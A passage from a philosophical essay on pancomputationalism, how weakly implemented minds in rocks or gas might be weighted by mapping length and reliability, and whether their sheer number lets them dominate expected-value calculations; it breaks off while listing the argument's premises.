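# Pancomputationalism, weakly implemented minds and fanaticism in expected-value ethics

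## What pancomputationalism says and why expected value theory is exposed to it

Pancomputationalism is the view that every physical system computes, including rocks, stars and pails of water as well as laptops and brains. In its strongest form, any sufficiently complex lump of matter carries out every computation. Many philosophers also think that having a mind consists in carrying out the right computation. Anyone who accepts both ideas has to conclude that ordinary matter is full of minds, some happy and some in agony. Someone might give the combination only a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, but estimate that, if it is true, there are a trillion trillion hidden minds for every living person. If she adds up welfare and weights each outcome by its probability, the hidden minds count a million billion times as much as living people (a trillion trillion divided by a billion), although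 she is almost certain that the hidden minds don't exist. Even if each hidden mind mattered only a billionth as much as a person, together they would still count a million times as much as living people.

### What it takes for matter to compute

A computation is a mathematical object. The machine that Alan Turing described in 1936, for example, consists of a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of instructions that determines the next step from the symbol under the head and the machine's internal state. We can prove theorems about this machine without building it. Philosophers call the relation between a physical system, such as a laptop, and the abstract computation it carries out *implementation*. They usually explain when a system implements a computation by appealing to a *mapping*, or interpretation, which is a rule that assigns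 computational states to physical states. The rule for a laptop is short because one range of voltages stands for 0 and another for 1 across the whole chip.

Mappings can also be less tidy. Brian Tomasik, an essayist on the ethics of suffering, gives a toy example on his website Reducing Suffering. He takes a Turing machine that uses only three squares of tape. Five numbers describe its configuration at any moment: the symbols on the three squares, the internal state and the position of the head. He then takes five drifting gas molecules. For each molecule at each of three successive moments, he notes its position and stipulates what that position means. For example, if molecule 3 is at the point (2.402347, 4.12384, 0.283001), the third square holds a 0. Fifteen such stipulations are enough to map the gas onto three successive configurations of the machine.

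With a different list of decrees, five other molecules could have been matched to this machine, or these five to a different one. The match comes entirely from the list, and nobody could write the list without first finding out where the molecules went and what the machine does. The philosopher Jack Copeland rejected such mappings for this reason, pointing out that people use a computer because they do not have the sequence of states in advance.

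The most permissive theory of implementation is the "simple mapping account", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) traces to Hilary Putnam. It holds that a system performs a computation as long as some mapping exists under which its physical transitions mirror the computational ones. On this account, a rock warming in the morning sun implements a NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If the temperatures T and T+2 stand for 0, and T+1 and T+3 stand for 1, the rock computes 0101 as it warms from T to T+3.

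### Computing something and computing everything

Müller (2014), in *Pancomputationalism*, thinks that Luciano Floridi coined the word "pancomputationalism" in 2004, and people have used it for very different claims. Dodig-Crnkovic and Müller (2009), in *A Dialogue Concerning Two World Systems*, list seven, ranging from the thesis that the universe is a computer to the much weaker claim that one can describe any process as if it were a computation. The weakest claim has no consequences for ethics. A meteorologist can simulate a thunderstorm on a computer without the storm being a computer, just as one can describe the storm as if it were angry without it feeling any anger.

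Versions of pancomputationalism differ in how many computations they attribute to each physical system, and this number is what matters for questions about minds. *Limited pancomputationalism* claims that every system performs at least one computation, perhaps a few. *Unlimited pancomputationalism* claims that every system performs every computation, or at least that every sufficiently complex system performs a vast number of different ones. The limited claim is respectable, because if a computation is simply the causal structure of a physical process, and everything has some causal structure, then everything computes something. The philosopher David Chalmers accepts the limited claim but is one of the main critics of the unlimited one.

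The unlimited claim began as an objection to computational theories of mind. Ian Hinckfuss imagined a pail of water in which so many microscopic processes go on that some of them might, by chance, run a human being's program for a moment. William Lycan published the example in 1981. John Searle later made a similar claim, that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. Putnam gave the rigorous version in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), where he offered a proof that every ordinary open system realizes every abstract finite automaton. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect. A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states and a rule that fixes which state follows which.

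Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through Putnam's proof step by step, using a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. The proof divides the period into seven one-minute stages, s1 to s7, and takes an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and so has to run through ABABABA. It then defines a physical state *a* as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and a physical state *b* as "s2 or s4 or s6", so the rock goes through *abababa*, as required. Since the stages never repeat, one can group them to match the run of any other automaton in the same way. Putnam's conclusion is weaker for automata with inputs and outputs. A rock does not have the right behaviour, but any system that has it implements every automaton with that behaviour,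 whatever goes on inside.

Chalmers objects that going through the right sequence of states once is not enough. The transitions must be reliable, so that whenever the system is in *a*, however it got there, it goes on to *b*. A rock that a gust of wind could have pushed into some other state does not meet that standard. The system must also match the automaton's whole table, including states it never entered and inputs it never received.

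These conditions exclude fewer systems than one might expect. Chalmers proves that a system implements every automaton without inputs if it contains a clock (a part that runs reliably through a series of states) and a dial (a part that stays in whatever position it is in). He thinks that most physical systems contain both, and concludes that automata of this kind are too trivial to describe a mind. He proposes using *combinatorial state automata* instead, whose states have many components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the table prescribes, so very few systems would implement a complicated one.

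If Chalmers's account is right, no rock thinks. But it is a proposal about how to understand implementation, and it has opponents. Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies that steps a machine never takes cannot affect what it feels. Expected value theory gives weight to small probabilities, so siding with the better argument does not settle the matter. A reader who is 99 per cent sure of Chalmers's account still has 1 per cent to divide among the alternatives, and even a very small share of that could give Putnam's conclusion a probability far above one in a billion.

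### From computation to welfare

These claims have no moral content without a theory of mind. The usual one is *computational functionalism*, the view that having a mind, or an experience, consists in implementing the right computation. Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, notes that writers on consciousness often call this view mainstream, and that functionalism, the broader family to which it belongs, was the most popular account of consciousness in a 2020 survey of philosophers. Part of its appeal is that it does not require a mind to be made of any particular material, so a silicon copy of a brain could feel what the brain feels.

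That neutrality means the theory also applies to the rock. If a rock implements every computation, it implements those of a person with toothache and a person in love, so on this theory it has both experiences. Putnam took the result as a refutation of computational functionalism. Chalmers kept the functionalism and adopted a stricter theory of implementation. Tomasik, in an essay on Reducing Suffering about suffering in fundamental physics, accepts a weaker form of the conclusion. He thinks that, for a functionalist, the theorem may show that even simple physical systems have some degree of morally relevant mental life.

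A *weakly implemented mind* is one whose computation a system implements only under a contrived, unreliable or partial mapping, like the list of decrees for the gas. Hardly anyone would give such a mind as much weight as a working brain, and Tomasik does not. He would weight each interpretation of a system by its plausibility, which amounts to assigning it an *implementation weight* between 0 and 1.

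*Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism?*, a commentary on the work of Anderson and Piccinini, argues that scientists can have principled reasons to prefer one computational description of a system even when others are also true of it. Cognitive science can therefore survive unlimited pancomputationalism, but it is much less clear that ethics can. A neuroscientist may ignore a description that is useless to her, but if that description is true of a rock and describes agony, the functionalist must account for that agony whether or not anybody finds the description useful. Saying that the observer's choice settles which computation is happening doesn't help, because, as Percy observes, I could then change whether you are conscious by looking at you differently.

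Limited pancomputationalism says that a stone performs only the computation that its own causal structure fixes. That computation has almost nothing in common with what happens in a suffering brain, so a functionalist can accept that the stone computes and deny that it feels anything. To conclude that stones matter morally, she would also have to hold that very simple computations matter a little.

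Tomasik (2014), in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, argues for that premise. He uses "computation" for any lawlike passage from input conditions to output conditions, so every physical process qualifies, and he finds no point between the simplest processes and those in a brain where experience could plausibly begin. His essay on physics compares the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot stove with the repulsion between two protons that are close together. Described abstractly enough, both are cases of withdrawing when a certain condition holds. The reflex is vastly more complex, and Tomasik allows that moral importance may fall off very steeply as computations get simpler, but he denies that it drops to zero.

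The lack of a sharp line does not show that even the simplest systems are slightly conscious, because a quantity can shrink smoothly and still reach zero. Someone could agree that consciousness comes in degrees, with no sudden jumps, and still hold that everything simpler than a worm has none.

Still, Chalmers's conditions on implementation undermine Putnam's theorem but not the premise about simple computations. Tomasik describes an automaton that only passes from one state to another, whatever the input. Any physical process robustly implements this automaton if we call everything before some moment the first state and everything after it the second. Someone who fully accepts Chalmers's account of implementation therefore still has to decide what to think of computations this simple.

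Both versions of pancomputationalism differ from panpsychism, which *If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?* defines as the thesis that the most fundamental physical things are phenomenally conscious, meaning there is something it is like to be them. Pancomputationalism is a thesis about what matter computes, and it doesn't imply that matter has minds unless one also accepts a functionalist account of the mind.

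### Expected value and fanaticism

*Expected value theory* is the rule that one should choose the option with the greatest probability-weighted sum of value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Under this rule, one may ignore a hypothesis only if its probability is zero, so even a hypothesis with one chance in a billion of being true has to be counted, though most people would forget about it. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) pairs the rule with totalism, on which the value of an outcome increases in proportion to the total welfare of all the lives in it, without limit. An additional life therefore counts for just as much when a trillion others already exist.

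For the hidden minds the sum has this form:

expected welfare at stake = *p* × *N* × *w* × *u*

Here *p* is one's *credence*, or degree of belief, that the minds exist; *N* is their number; *w* is the implementation weight of each; and *u* is the welfare at stake in a clearly implemented mind, such as a human being's. A choice should depend only on the part of this total that it can change. But *p* and *w* would have to be extraordinarily small to offset the values of *N* that physics allows.

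The feature of expected value theory at work here is *fanaticism*, which lets tiny probabilities of enough value outweigh any sure, modest good. In Wilkinson's formal version, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* so large that a gamble with probability ε of *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting *v* for certain. Expected value theory implies this because the gamble's expected value is ε*V*, which exceeds *v* whenever *V* is greater than *v*/ε.

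The standard illustration is *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), a short dialogue whose name Bostrom credits to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway. The ten livres in it are worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger says he has magical powers and promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the man can and will deliver. But 10¹⁸ days at a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ come to an expected 100 days, and Pascal would give up only one. He measures value in happy days and sets no upper limit on it, so he can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet. Every quantity in the story is finite, so he cannot blame the paradoxes of infinity.

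Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal has a better defence. He gives the mugger perhaps one chance in a thousand of returning with 100 livres, and a far lower chance of returning with 20,000, since he doubts that the man has that much money. His credence falls as the promise grows, and if it falls fast enough, the product of the two stays bounded.

It is hard to see how this defence would apply to pancomputationalism, where nobody is promising anything. The number of hidden minds depends partly on how much matter there is. Astronomers estimate that the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and they reached that figure without considering whether rocks have minds. If they discovered that the universe was ten times larger, the stakes would rise, but our credence in Putnam's theorem would stay roughly the same rather than falling tenfold.

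### Where the worry comes from

The worry began with panpsychism. In the summer of 2006 Tomasik read "Utilitarianism and interpersonal comparison" by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, which introduced him to that view, and he replied in an email that he has since published on Reducing Suffering. He asked whether giving panpsychism any probability above zero might significantly affect our calculations of expected utility. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that every chunk of matter larger than about 1,000 cubic centimetres is conscious, in which case nonliving consciousness would exceed all living consciousness by many orders of magnitude. As a possible way out, he suggested that since we have no idea what it is like to be a rock, perhaps the expected effect of anything we do on a rock's welfare is zero. Tomasik now thinks this was too quick, because a little more reflection might give us some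 reason to expect more suffering than happiness in matter, or the reverse.

Bostrom seems to have had much the same thought. Tomasik reports that Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, mentioned by email that Bostrom had wondered whether tiny amounts of consciousness in physics, even if unlikely, might dominate a utilitarian's expected-value calculations. This account is second-hand, and Bostrom's paper on Pascal's mugging does not discuss physics.

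Tomasik did not take the argument seriously until 2014, when he came to believe that all physical processes are computations with some trace of consciousness. He knows that it resembles the mugging, and writes that one can make up any number of such wagers, each with a different consideration that seems to swamp the rest. He thinks nobody should take them at face value. He changed his mind about this one because it no longer looked like a random pick from an enormous set of possibilities. It appeared to follow from his existing beliefs about minds, together with the most widely accepted scenarios for the future of the universe. This will carry weight with people who share those beliefs, but a dualist will still see minds in rocks as one wild possibility among many.

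## How a weakly implemented mind is given a weight

Of the four quantities multiplied in the sum for the hidden minds, the implementation weight *w* is the hardest to determine. Astronomers can estimate how much matter there is, but no instrument could measure how far a rock implements a toothache. Tomasik denies that there is any such fact to measure. He thinks physics is all there is, and we call some physical systems "conscious" in much the way we call some arrangements of wood "tables". On his view, the weight expresses how natural that description is. Philosophers who take consciousness to be a further fact can instead read the weight as the amount of experience a system produces. On either view, somebody has to choose a rule for assigning it.

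### A sum over interpretations

Tomasik starts with a physical system *p*, such as the five drifting gas molecules. An interpretation *i* is a mapping from the states of the system to the states of some computation, and *c*(*p*, *i*) is the computation one gets by reading *p* through *i*. A function *V* gives the moral value of each computation, negative for suffering and positive for happiness. Another function, *w*, gives the weight that each interpretation deserves. The value of the system is then

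value of *p* = Σᵢ *V*(*c*(*p*, *i*)) × *w*(*p*, *i*, *c*(*p*, *i*))

The sum runs over every possible interpretation, and the weights for any one system add up to 1.

For simplicity, suppose a lump of matter had only three interpretations. On the first, it is a thermostat, with value 0 and weight 0.9997. On the second, it is a person in pain, with value −100 and weight 0.0002. On the third, it is a person in bliss, with value +100 and weight 0.0001. The lump's value is the weighted sum, −0.02 + 0.01 = −0.01, so it matters one ten-thousandth as much as a person in pain.

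A rock that implements every computation has one unit of weight to divide among them. Its value is a weighted average of theirs, so it can be no worse than the worst computation and no better than the best. However many minds a rock implements according to Putnam's theorem, together they count for no more than one clearly implemented mind.

The same rule applies to brains. Your brain also has contrived interpretations, so the natural one, on which you are reading this sentence, gets less than the whole unit of weight. On a scale where a working brain counts as 1, a rock's mind counts as the weight of the rock's mapping divided by the weight of the brain's natural mapping.

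### The length of the mapping

Tomasik bases *w* mainly on simplicity. Someone could read almost any program into a laptop's chip by deciding separately, for each location, whether a given voltage there means 0 or 1, instead of using one rule for the whole chip. The program would then come from the list of decisions rather than from the chip.

He suggests penalising this by the *description length* of the mapping, also called its Kolmogorov complexity. This is the number of bits, *K*, in the shortest program that takes a full description of the physical system and produces the matching description of the computation at each time step. The weight is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves it.

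The criterion also works for loosely described processes. Let "reinforcement" mean that a system doing X goes on to do X to a greater degree. A falling ball fits this definition naturally because it speeds up. A ball that drops for five seconds and then lies still fits only if X means "falling before the fifth second, or lying on the ground after it", and the added clause makes the mapping longer.

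Contributors to internet mailing lists had worked out much of this in the late 1990s. Blenkinsop (1999), in *Re: Computability of consciousness*, quotes a puzzle from the programmer Hal Finney. Three claims seem true but cannot all be true: whether a system runs a given program is a matter of interpretation, running the right program creates a conscious being, and whether a given conscious being exists is an objective matter. To escape the puzzle, Finney denied that all computational descriptions of a system are equally valid and used Kolmogorov complexity to rank them.

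Two months earlier, in *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?*, Finney (1999) had developed a suggestion by another contributor, Wei Dai, using the example of a brain-sized vat of water. A neuron-sized region of the water contains billions of molecules, which collide billions of times in the time a neuron takes to fire. Somebody could therefore pick out a few collisions whose pattern matches the firing of every neuron in Finney's head. But a program that picked the right collisions would need to contain something like a full simulation of his brain, so the water contributes almost nothing to his mind.

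Finney (2008), in *Re: MGA 1*, later gave rough figures for the difference in program length. A program that simulates the universe from simple laws, locates a brain and records its neural events might take tens of thousands of bits. A program that starts from a rock would have to contain all of the neural activity itself, which amounts to billions of bits.

Finney noticed that this weighting is odd. Thinking seems to be an inner matter, and nothing inside a pattern indicates whether it is in plain view or lost among noise, so it is unclear why being hard to find should make it less conscious. He replied that anyone who already gives more weight to short programs has no reason to object to giving more weight to short output as well. That will satisfy only people who accept the weighting of programs. The objection is less of a problem for Tomasik, since on his view there is no inner fact that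 the weight could misrepresent.

*K* also depends on the programming language. *Re: implementations*, a post from the same discussions, raises the worry that simplicity may therefore have no unique definition. The usual answer is that a program in one general-purpose language will run in another if one adds a translator, so the values of *K* in the two languages differ by at most the translator's length. A change of language could still close a gap of twenty bits between two mappings, but only a bizarre language with the rock's mapping already built in could close a gap of a billion bits.

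Each extra bit of program length halves a mind's weight, so small differences in length matter. Leuenberger (2021), in *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, applies 2⁻ᴷ to minds that nobody would call contrived, a philosopher and an accurate computer simulation of that philosopher, neither of whom can tell which one they are. A program that has tracked the electric charges in a biological brain is already close to describing what the neurons do. In a computer, the charges stand for numbers, and the numbers stand, through layers of software, for the shapes and voltages of virtual neurons, so the program has to be longer. An extra 20 bits would leave the simulation with about a millionth of the philosopher's consciousness, and real software is far more complicated than that. Leuenberger accepts that the simulation would be far less conscious than the philosopher.

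Finney's version has the equally strange consequence that a lasting record of somebody's brain activity might contribute far more to the experience than the living brain did, because the record takes fewer bits to locate in time.

I doubt many people will believe either result. A faithful copy of a brain doesn't seem to feel only a millionth as much as the original just because its software is long. Perhaps 2⁻ᴷ measures how easily an observer could find a mind, which may differ from how much of a mind there is.

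### Reliability and unused branches

For Chalmers, a system must be reliable and match the automaton's whole table, or it doesn't implement the computation. Tomasik instead lets both conditions raise or lower *w*. He illustrates the second with a rule under which Santa Claus goes to New York if it is windy in London, and the Earth orbits the sun if it is not. On a still day, the Earth orbits the sun as the rule requires, but Santa wouldn't have gone to New York if it had been windy. The interpretation therefore gets less weight than it would in a world where Santa does respond to the London wind, even though the same things happen in both worlds that day.

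Mark Bishop thinks robustness under other inputs cannot be a requirement for experience. If it were, deleting a section of a robot's state table would change what the robot feels, even when we know in advance that its input will never reach that section. Adding a section of nonsense that the robot never enters would also change what it feels.

Tomasik shares the concern and gives a more concrete case. Suppose a long Python program, R, is conscious by Chalmers's standard and runs on an input, X. That input fixes the values of R's variables, so a programmer can write them into the code beforehand. Many of the program's conditionals then have only one possible outcome, and the programmer can delete the branches that never run. The stripped program performs roughly the same operations as R does on X, without the overhead of branching. (Tomasik assumes a computer that doesn't run branches speculatively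 and discard the results.) Chalmers's view seems to imply that R is conscious on this input and that the stripped program is less so.

Mallah (2007), in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*, defends the requirement against a similar case from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. A heap of electronic switches joined by a tangle of wires could run a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each respond to their neighbours. Nobody looking at the heap could see a grid, and only the facts about which switch affects which make it this automaton. Switches that act at random could happen, for a while, to behave in the same way. Mallah thinks these surely aren't running the automaton, so activity alone cannot be enough.

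On Mallah's account, the stripped program no longer implements the original computation, but it implements a related one, which may be enough for consciousness. A system that only replays a recording, without each step depending on the last, implements no computation of interest.

This saves Tomasik's example but raises a problem. A programmer could keep replacing steps with their known results until only a replay was left. Somewhere along the way the experience would have to disappear, although the sequence of results stayed the same. A weight that falls gradually makes the change less abrupt, but Bishop argued that parts that never run should make no difference at all.

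This dispute makes little difference for rocks, provided that simplicity also counts. Putnam's mapping needs a separate entry for each stage of the rock's history, so it is long whether or not we ask what the rock would have done in other circumstances. Finney's version of the penalty also gives some weight to robustness without a separate rule. Suppose that thousands of synapses in a woman's brain stop working and, by luck, cosmic rays trigger the right neurons anyway. The shortest program for reading her brain would probably need hundreds of extra bits to account for the accident, which would cut her brain's contribution by a factor of at least 2¹⁰⁰.

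Robustness can also help settle whether a system is suffering or enjoying itself. Tomasik imagines an agent that learns from rewards. It takes an action three times, receives the signals 0011, 0110 and 0111, and keeps taking the action. The next three signals are 1111, 1011 and 1000, and then it stops. If the signals are ordinary binary numbers, the later three are larger, and it is hard to see why the agent stopped. If they are in the common notation where a leading 1 marks a negative number, the later three are −1, −5 and −8, and its behaviour makes sense. A rock under Putnam's mapping has no such behaviour to check a reading against, so we could reinterpret its agony as bliss by changing the mapping.

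### Fractions of an experience

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, also arrives at fractional minds, but without ranking interpretations. He first argues that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences rather than one. If they shared one experience, there would be no moral objection to copying a brain in severe pain, and in an infinite universe, where every possible brain state already exists somewhere, nobody could ever cause new pain.

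He then assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and asks when one such computer becomes two. He imagines a plane running along the length of a copper wire inside it, with no current crossing the plane. He then slides a thin sheet of insulation in along that plane, and finally pulls the two halves of the wire apart. Doing this to every component produces two computers running the same program and so, by the earlier argument, two experiences. Imagining a plane changes nothing, and the last step only moves apart two things that already work separately, so the second mind must appear when the insulation goes in. Before that step, current would have flowed across the plane if something had blocked half the wire, and afterwards it could not.

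Bostrom considers two ways of inserting the insulation gradually. In Case 1, the engineer splits one component at a time. Doubling individual logic gates, whose outputs merge again immediately, produces no second experience, because what a single gate computes is "far too simple for phenomenal experience to supervene upon it". As the doubled stretches of circuit grow, one eventually becomes large enough, and stays separate for long enough, to produce some experience by itself. A fragment of the original experience then exists twice. The number of duplicated fragments can vary, but each duplicate is a complete copy.

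In Case 2, the engineer puts a very thin sheet through every component at once and slowly thickens it. Bostrom models a leaky sheet as a device that lets a signal across with probability *P*. There is one computer when *P* is 1 and two when *P* is 0. At values in between, the halves will usually interfere with each other, but on a very lucky run no signal crosses and each half completes the program as though it were alone. If implementing a program requires some reliability, and reliability comes in degrees, then whether the experience has occurred twice on such a run also seems to be a matter of degree.

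The same problem arises for one computer with unreliable parts. Suppose an AND gate, which should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1, has an intrinsic 99 per cent chance of giving the correct output each time. A computer made of such parts would usually go wrong, but occasionally it would run a whole program correctly by luck. Bostrom imagines a series of computers, from perfectly reliable ones to ones whose parts produce pure noise, and supposes that each happens to run the program correctly. The perfectly reliable computers produce an experience, while those that run on pure noise produce none. For the computers in between, we cannot say that some parts of the experience are present and others missing, because no part has more claim to be present than any other. It is also implausible that the whole experience vanishes at some exact level of unreliability. Bostrom concludes that the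 quantity of experience falls smoothly as the parts become less reliable, so a system might produce 0.85 of a mind.

The fraction measures how much of an experience there is, not how it feels. A pain of quantity 0.3 is just as sharp as a pain of quantity 1, but there is less of it, in the same way that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do. An expected-value calculation can use this number directly.

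Bostrom's argument depends on rejecting a sharp cut-off, but one can reject a cut-off without accepting fractions. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, argue that on most naturalistic theories the processes behind consciousness can be partly present or can overlap, so they too find sudden jumps implausible. But they distinguish cases where the number of subjects is a fraction between zero and one, such as 0.3589, from cases where there is no determinate number. If there is no determinate number for the lucky computer, we have no definite number to multiply by. Bostrom answers that we could then adopt fractions as a more precise version of our blunt concept of a mind. That seems reasonable, but it makes the fraction partly a decision about how to use the concept, and the smoothness of the series does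 not determine whether a computer halfway along it has 0.5 of a mind or 0.0001.

None of this implies by itself that rocks should be given weight. Every computer in Bostrom's series has parts that tend, at least slightly, to do what the program requires, except for those at the far end, which produce no mind. A rock under Putnam's mapping has no parts with such tendencies. A rock does reliably perform some very simple computations, but they are no more complex than a logic gate's, which Bostrom thinks are too simple for experience.

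Lucky runs are also extremely rare. If each operation has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding and the program needs a million of them, the chance of a perfect run is 0.99^1,000,000, or about 10^−4,365. Even if each lucky run counted as almost a whole mind, there would be very few of them.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) later included the idea among the tentative claims in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They suggest that the quantity of conscious experience may vary with "implementation robustness", as well as with the number of copies and the duration. A system's implementation is more robust if the system is a less ambiguous instance of the computation. They also propose that significant degrees of consciousness require significant computation and complexity.

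A requirement for significant consciousness doesn't rule out insignificant amounts in simple systems such as rocks, and insignificant amounts are enough for the argument if there are enough such systems. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that many existing theories, taken literally, make exceedingly simple systems conscious to at least some degree, though they add that those theories or readings could be wrong.

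### Complicated minds vanish and simple ones remain

Neither Tomasik nor Finney calculates the weight of a particular rock, so the arithmetic here is not theirs. If reading a person's experience into a rock takes a mapping of one billion bits, which is Finney's lower figure, the weight is proportional to 2^−1,000,000,000, or about 10^−301,000,000. Dividing by the weight of a brain's natural mapping makes no real difference, since a mapping of 10,000 bits would change the exponent by only about 3,000.

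The size of the universe cannot make up for a number this small. Suppose each of the 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had hosted a new contrived person in every Planck time (the shortest interval physicists consider meaningful) since the Big Bang. That would be about 10¹⁴¹ people. Their combined weight would still be about 10^−301,000,000, because adding 141 to an exponent of minus 301 million hardly changes it.

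The result is the opposite for very simple computations. The mapping for Tomasik's two-state automaton only has to specify when the state changes. If that takes 30 bits, the automaton's weight is proportional to 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. Because 2⁻ᴷ is larger for shorter mappings, it gives more weight to computations that run for only a few steps, since even a contrived mapping for them has little to specify.

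This creates a problem even for human brains. A brain also passes from one state to another, so it implements the two-state automaton, and with a much shorter mapping than the one under which it implements a person. If the mapping for the person takes 10,000 bits and the mapping for the automaton takes 30, the formula gives the automaton about 10^3,000 times as much weight. Unless *V* assigns the person at least that many times as much value, most of the value in a brain will come from trivial computations it shares with everything else.

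Tomasik sees the difficulty and mentions two responses. *V* may be so small for simple computations that they don't dominate, or simple computations may really be what matters most. Lowering *w* doesn't help, because a rock implements the two-state automaton as robustly as anything could. Anyone who wants to discount simple computations has to argue that they have little or no value, and the length of the mapping is irrelevant to that argument.

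He also tries a version of *w* that favours simplicity less strongly. He treats the computation and its interpretation as a hypothesis that explains the physical system, and defines *w* as the probability of the hypothesis given the system. By Bayes' theorem, this is proportional to the prior probability of the hypothesis, which is higher for simple hypotheses, multiplied by the probability that the hypothesis would produce exactly this system, which is higher for detailed ones. Physicists judge their theories by the same standard, so given enough data, the hypothesis with the highest *w* would be the laws of physics, not the hoped-for compromise between the trivial automaton and a full description of every particle. The laws of physics correctly describe what the rock is doing, but we can't tell from them whether it is in pain.

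Complicated minds can't be dismissed as safely as the figure of 10^−301,000,000 suggests, because that figure depends on the exponential penalty, and nobody can be certain that this penalty is right. Suppose someone gives one chance in a million to a gentler rule, on which the weight of a mapping is 1 divided by its length in bits. A billion-bit mapping gets a weight of 10⁻⁹ under that rule, so its expected weight is at least 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹⁵, however small its weight is under the rule they think correct. When we average over rules, the most generous rule that we take at all seriously largely determines the result.

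### Counting the systems

Tomasik's formula divides one unit of weight among the interpretations of each system, but it doesn't limit the number of systems. In *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, Tomasik (2015) considers the most inclusive option, which is to count every subset of the matter in the universe as a system. A set of *N* particles has 2ᴺ subsets, since each particle can be in or out. For 10⁸⁰ atoms, that is 2 to the power of 10⁸⁰ systems. Most of them are absurd, such as the one consisting of half of Tomasik's brain and half the brain of somebody on the other side of the planet. Others differ only trivially, such as his body alone, his body plus a cubic centimetre of air in front of his forehead, and his body plus a wedge of air near his left little finger.

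Any fixed penalty gives way before numbers like these. Suppose that every subset of a lump of rock contained one contrived person, under a mapping of *K* bits, and that choosing the subset cost nothing. The total weight would be

2ᴺ × 2⁻ᴷ = 2ᴺ⁻ᴷ

which is greater than 1 as soon as the lump has more than *K* particles. If *K* is a billion, a speck of rock less than a thousandth of a millimetre across is large enough. A kilogram of rock has more than 10²⁵ atoms, so the billion-bit penalty that seemed to abolish its hidden people would barely reduce their total.

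Philosophers have reached even larger counts of minds through arguments that don't involve rocks. Monton and Goldberg (2006) argue in *The problem of the many minds* that if the mind depends on the brain, and every particle has some size and consists of infinitely many points, then each working brain has infinitely many minds, all exactly alike.

The obvious remedy is to make the weight also depend on the number of bits needed to specify the subset. Specifying which of *N* particles are included takes one bit per particle, and most subsets have no much shorter description. A typical subset then has weight 2⁻⁽ᴺ⁺ᴷ⁾, and all 2ᴺ subsets together have weight 2⁻ᴷ, so the contrived people are negligible again.

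The total weight of every mind in every subset is at most 1, however large *N* is. This follows from a theorem called the Kraft inequality. Every possible choice of subset and mapping can be written as a string of bits, in a code where no complete string is the beginning of another. If we toss a fair coin repeatedly and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the chance that the tosses begin with a particular string of length *L* is 2⁻ᴸ. At most one string in the code can match, so these chances cannot add up to more than 1.

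The cap also applies to ordinary people. Leuenberger points out that the number of bits needed to pick one mind out of many grows with the logarithm of how many there are. Picking one person out of 8.6 billion takes 33 bits, which multiplies each person's weight by 2⁻³³, or one in 8.6 billion. If the population doubles, everyone needs a 34th bit and counts half as much, so the total stays the same and the sum becomes an average. A totalist, for whom every additional life counts in full, cannot accept this. It also contradicts Bostrom and Shulman, who hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one, other things being equal.

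A totalist could reduce a subset's weight for the bits needed to describe its shape, but not its location. Any particle could serve as the starting point without reducing the weight, but each bit needed to specify which other particles to include and how to read them would reduce it. The Kraft inequality limits the total weight for each starting point to 1, so the total over *N* particles is at most *N*. The total can now grow with the amount of matter, but at most in proportion to it rather than exponentially.

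Mallah gets a similar limit without a penalty for bits. He imagines a machine whose switches can take any value from −*n* to +*n* but use only −*s* and +*s*. One mapping might include switches of size 1, 3, 6 and *s*, and another those of size 2 and *s*. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ lists of sizes that include *s*, and the machine implements the same computation under each of them, yet it obviously performs the computation only once. If every list counted separately, a being whose brain had large switches could claim as many votes as a whole nation.

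Mallah's solution is to count only independent implementations. On one version of his test, implementations are independent if each could have started in any of its states, whatever states the others were in. The machine counts as one implementation because no two of its lists could start with different bits. Tomasik's body and his body plus some air count as one mind for the same reason.

A short calculation, which is not in Mallah's paper, shows how much this limits the count in classical physics. If *k* independent implementations have at least two possible states each, they have at least 2ᵏ joint states, and each joint state needs a different physical state. A system of *N* particles with *m* distinguishable states each has only *m*ᴺ physical states. So *k* can be at most *N* × log₂ *m*, a limit that again grows in proportion to the number of particles.

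Tomasik still counts the most salient systems at each level of organisation, such as cells, animals and perhaps societies, and calls this method a kludge. It keeps the number of systems manageable, but he regards every subsystem of the universe as conscious to some degree, so he has no principled reason to stop at cells. If each atom also counts, with a weight of one in a billion for some very simple computation, a kilogram of rock has a total weight of more than 10¹⁶. Its moral importance then depends on how much each of those computations is worth.

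## How the count of weak minds comes to dominate the sum

The universe contains far more matter than a kilogram of rock, so even tiny weights can add up to an enormous total. The argument that hidden minds outweigh everyone else has five premises.

1. *Credence.* There is some probability *p*, greater than zero, that ordinary matter contains weakly implemented minds whose welfare matters.
2. *Weight.* If these minds exist, each counts on average for some fraction *w* of a person, and *w* is also greater than zero.
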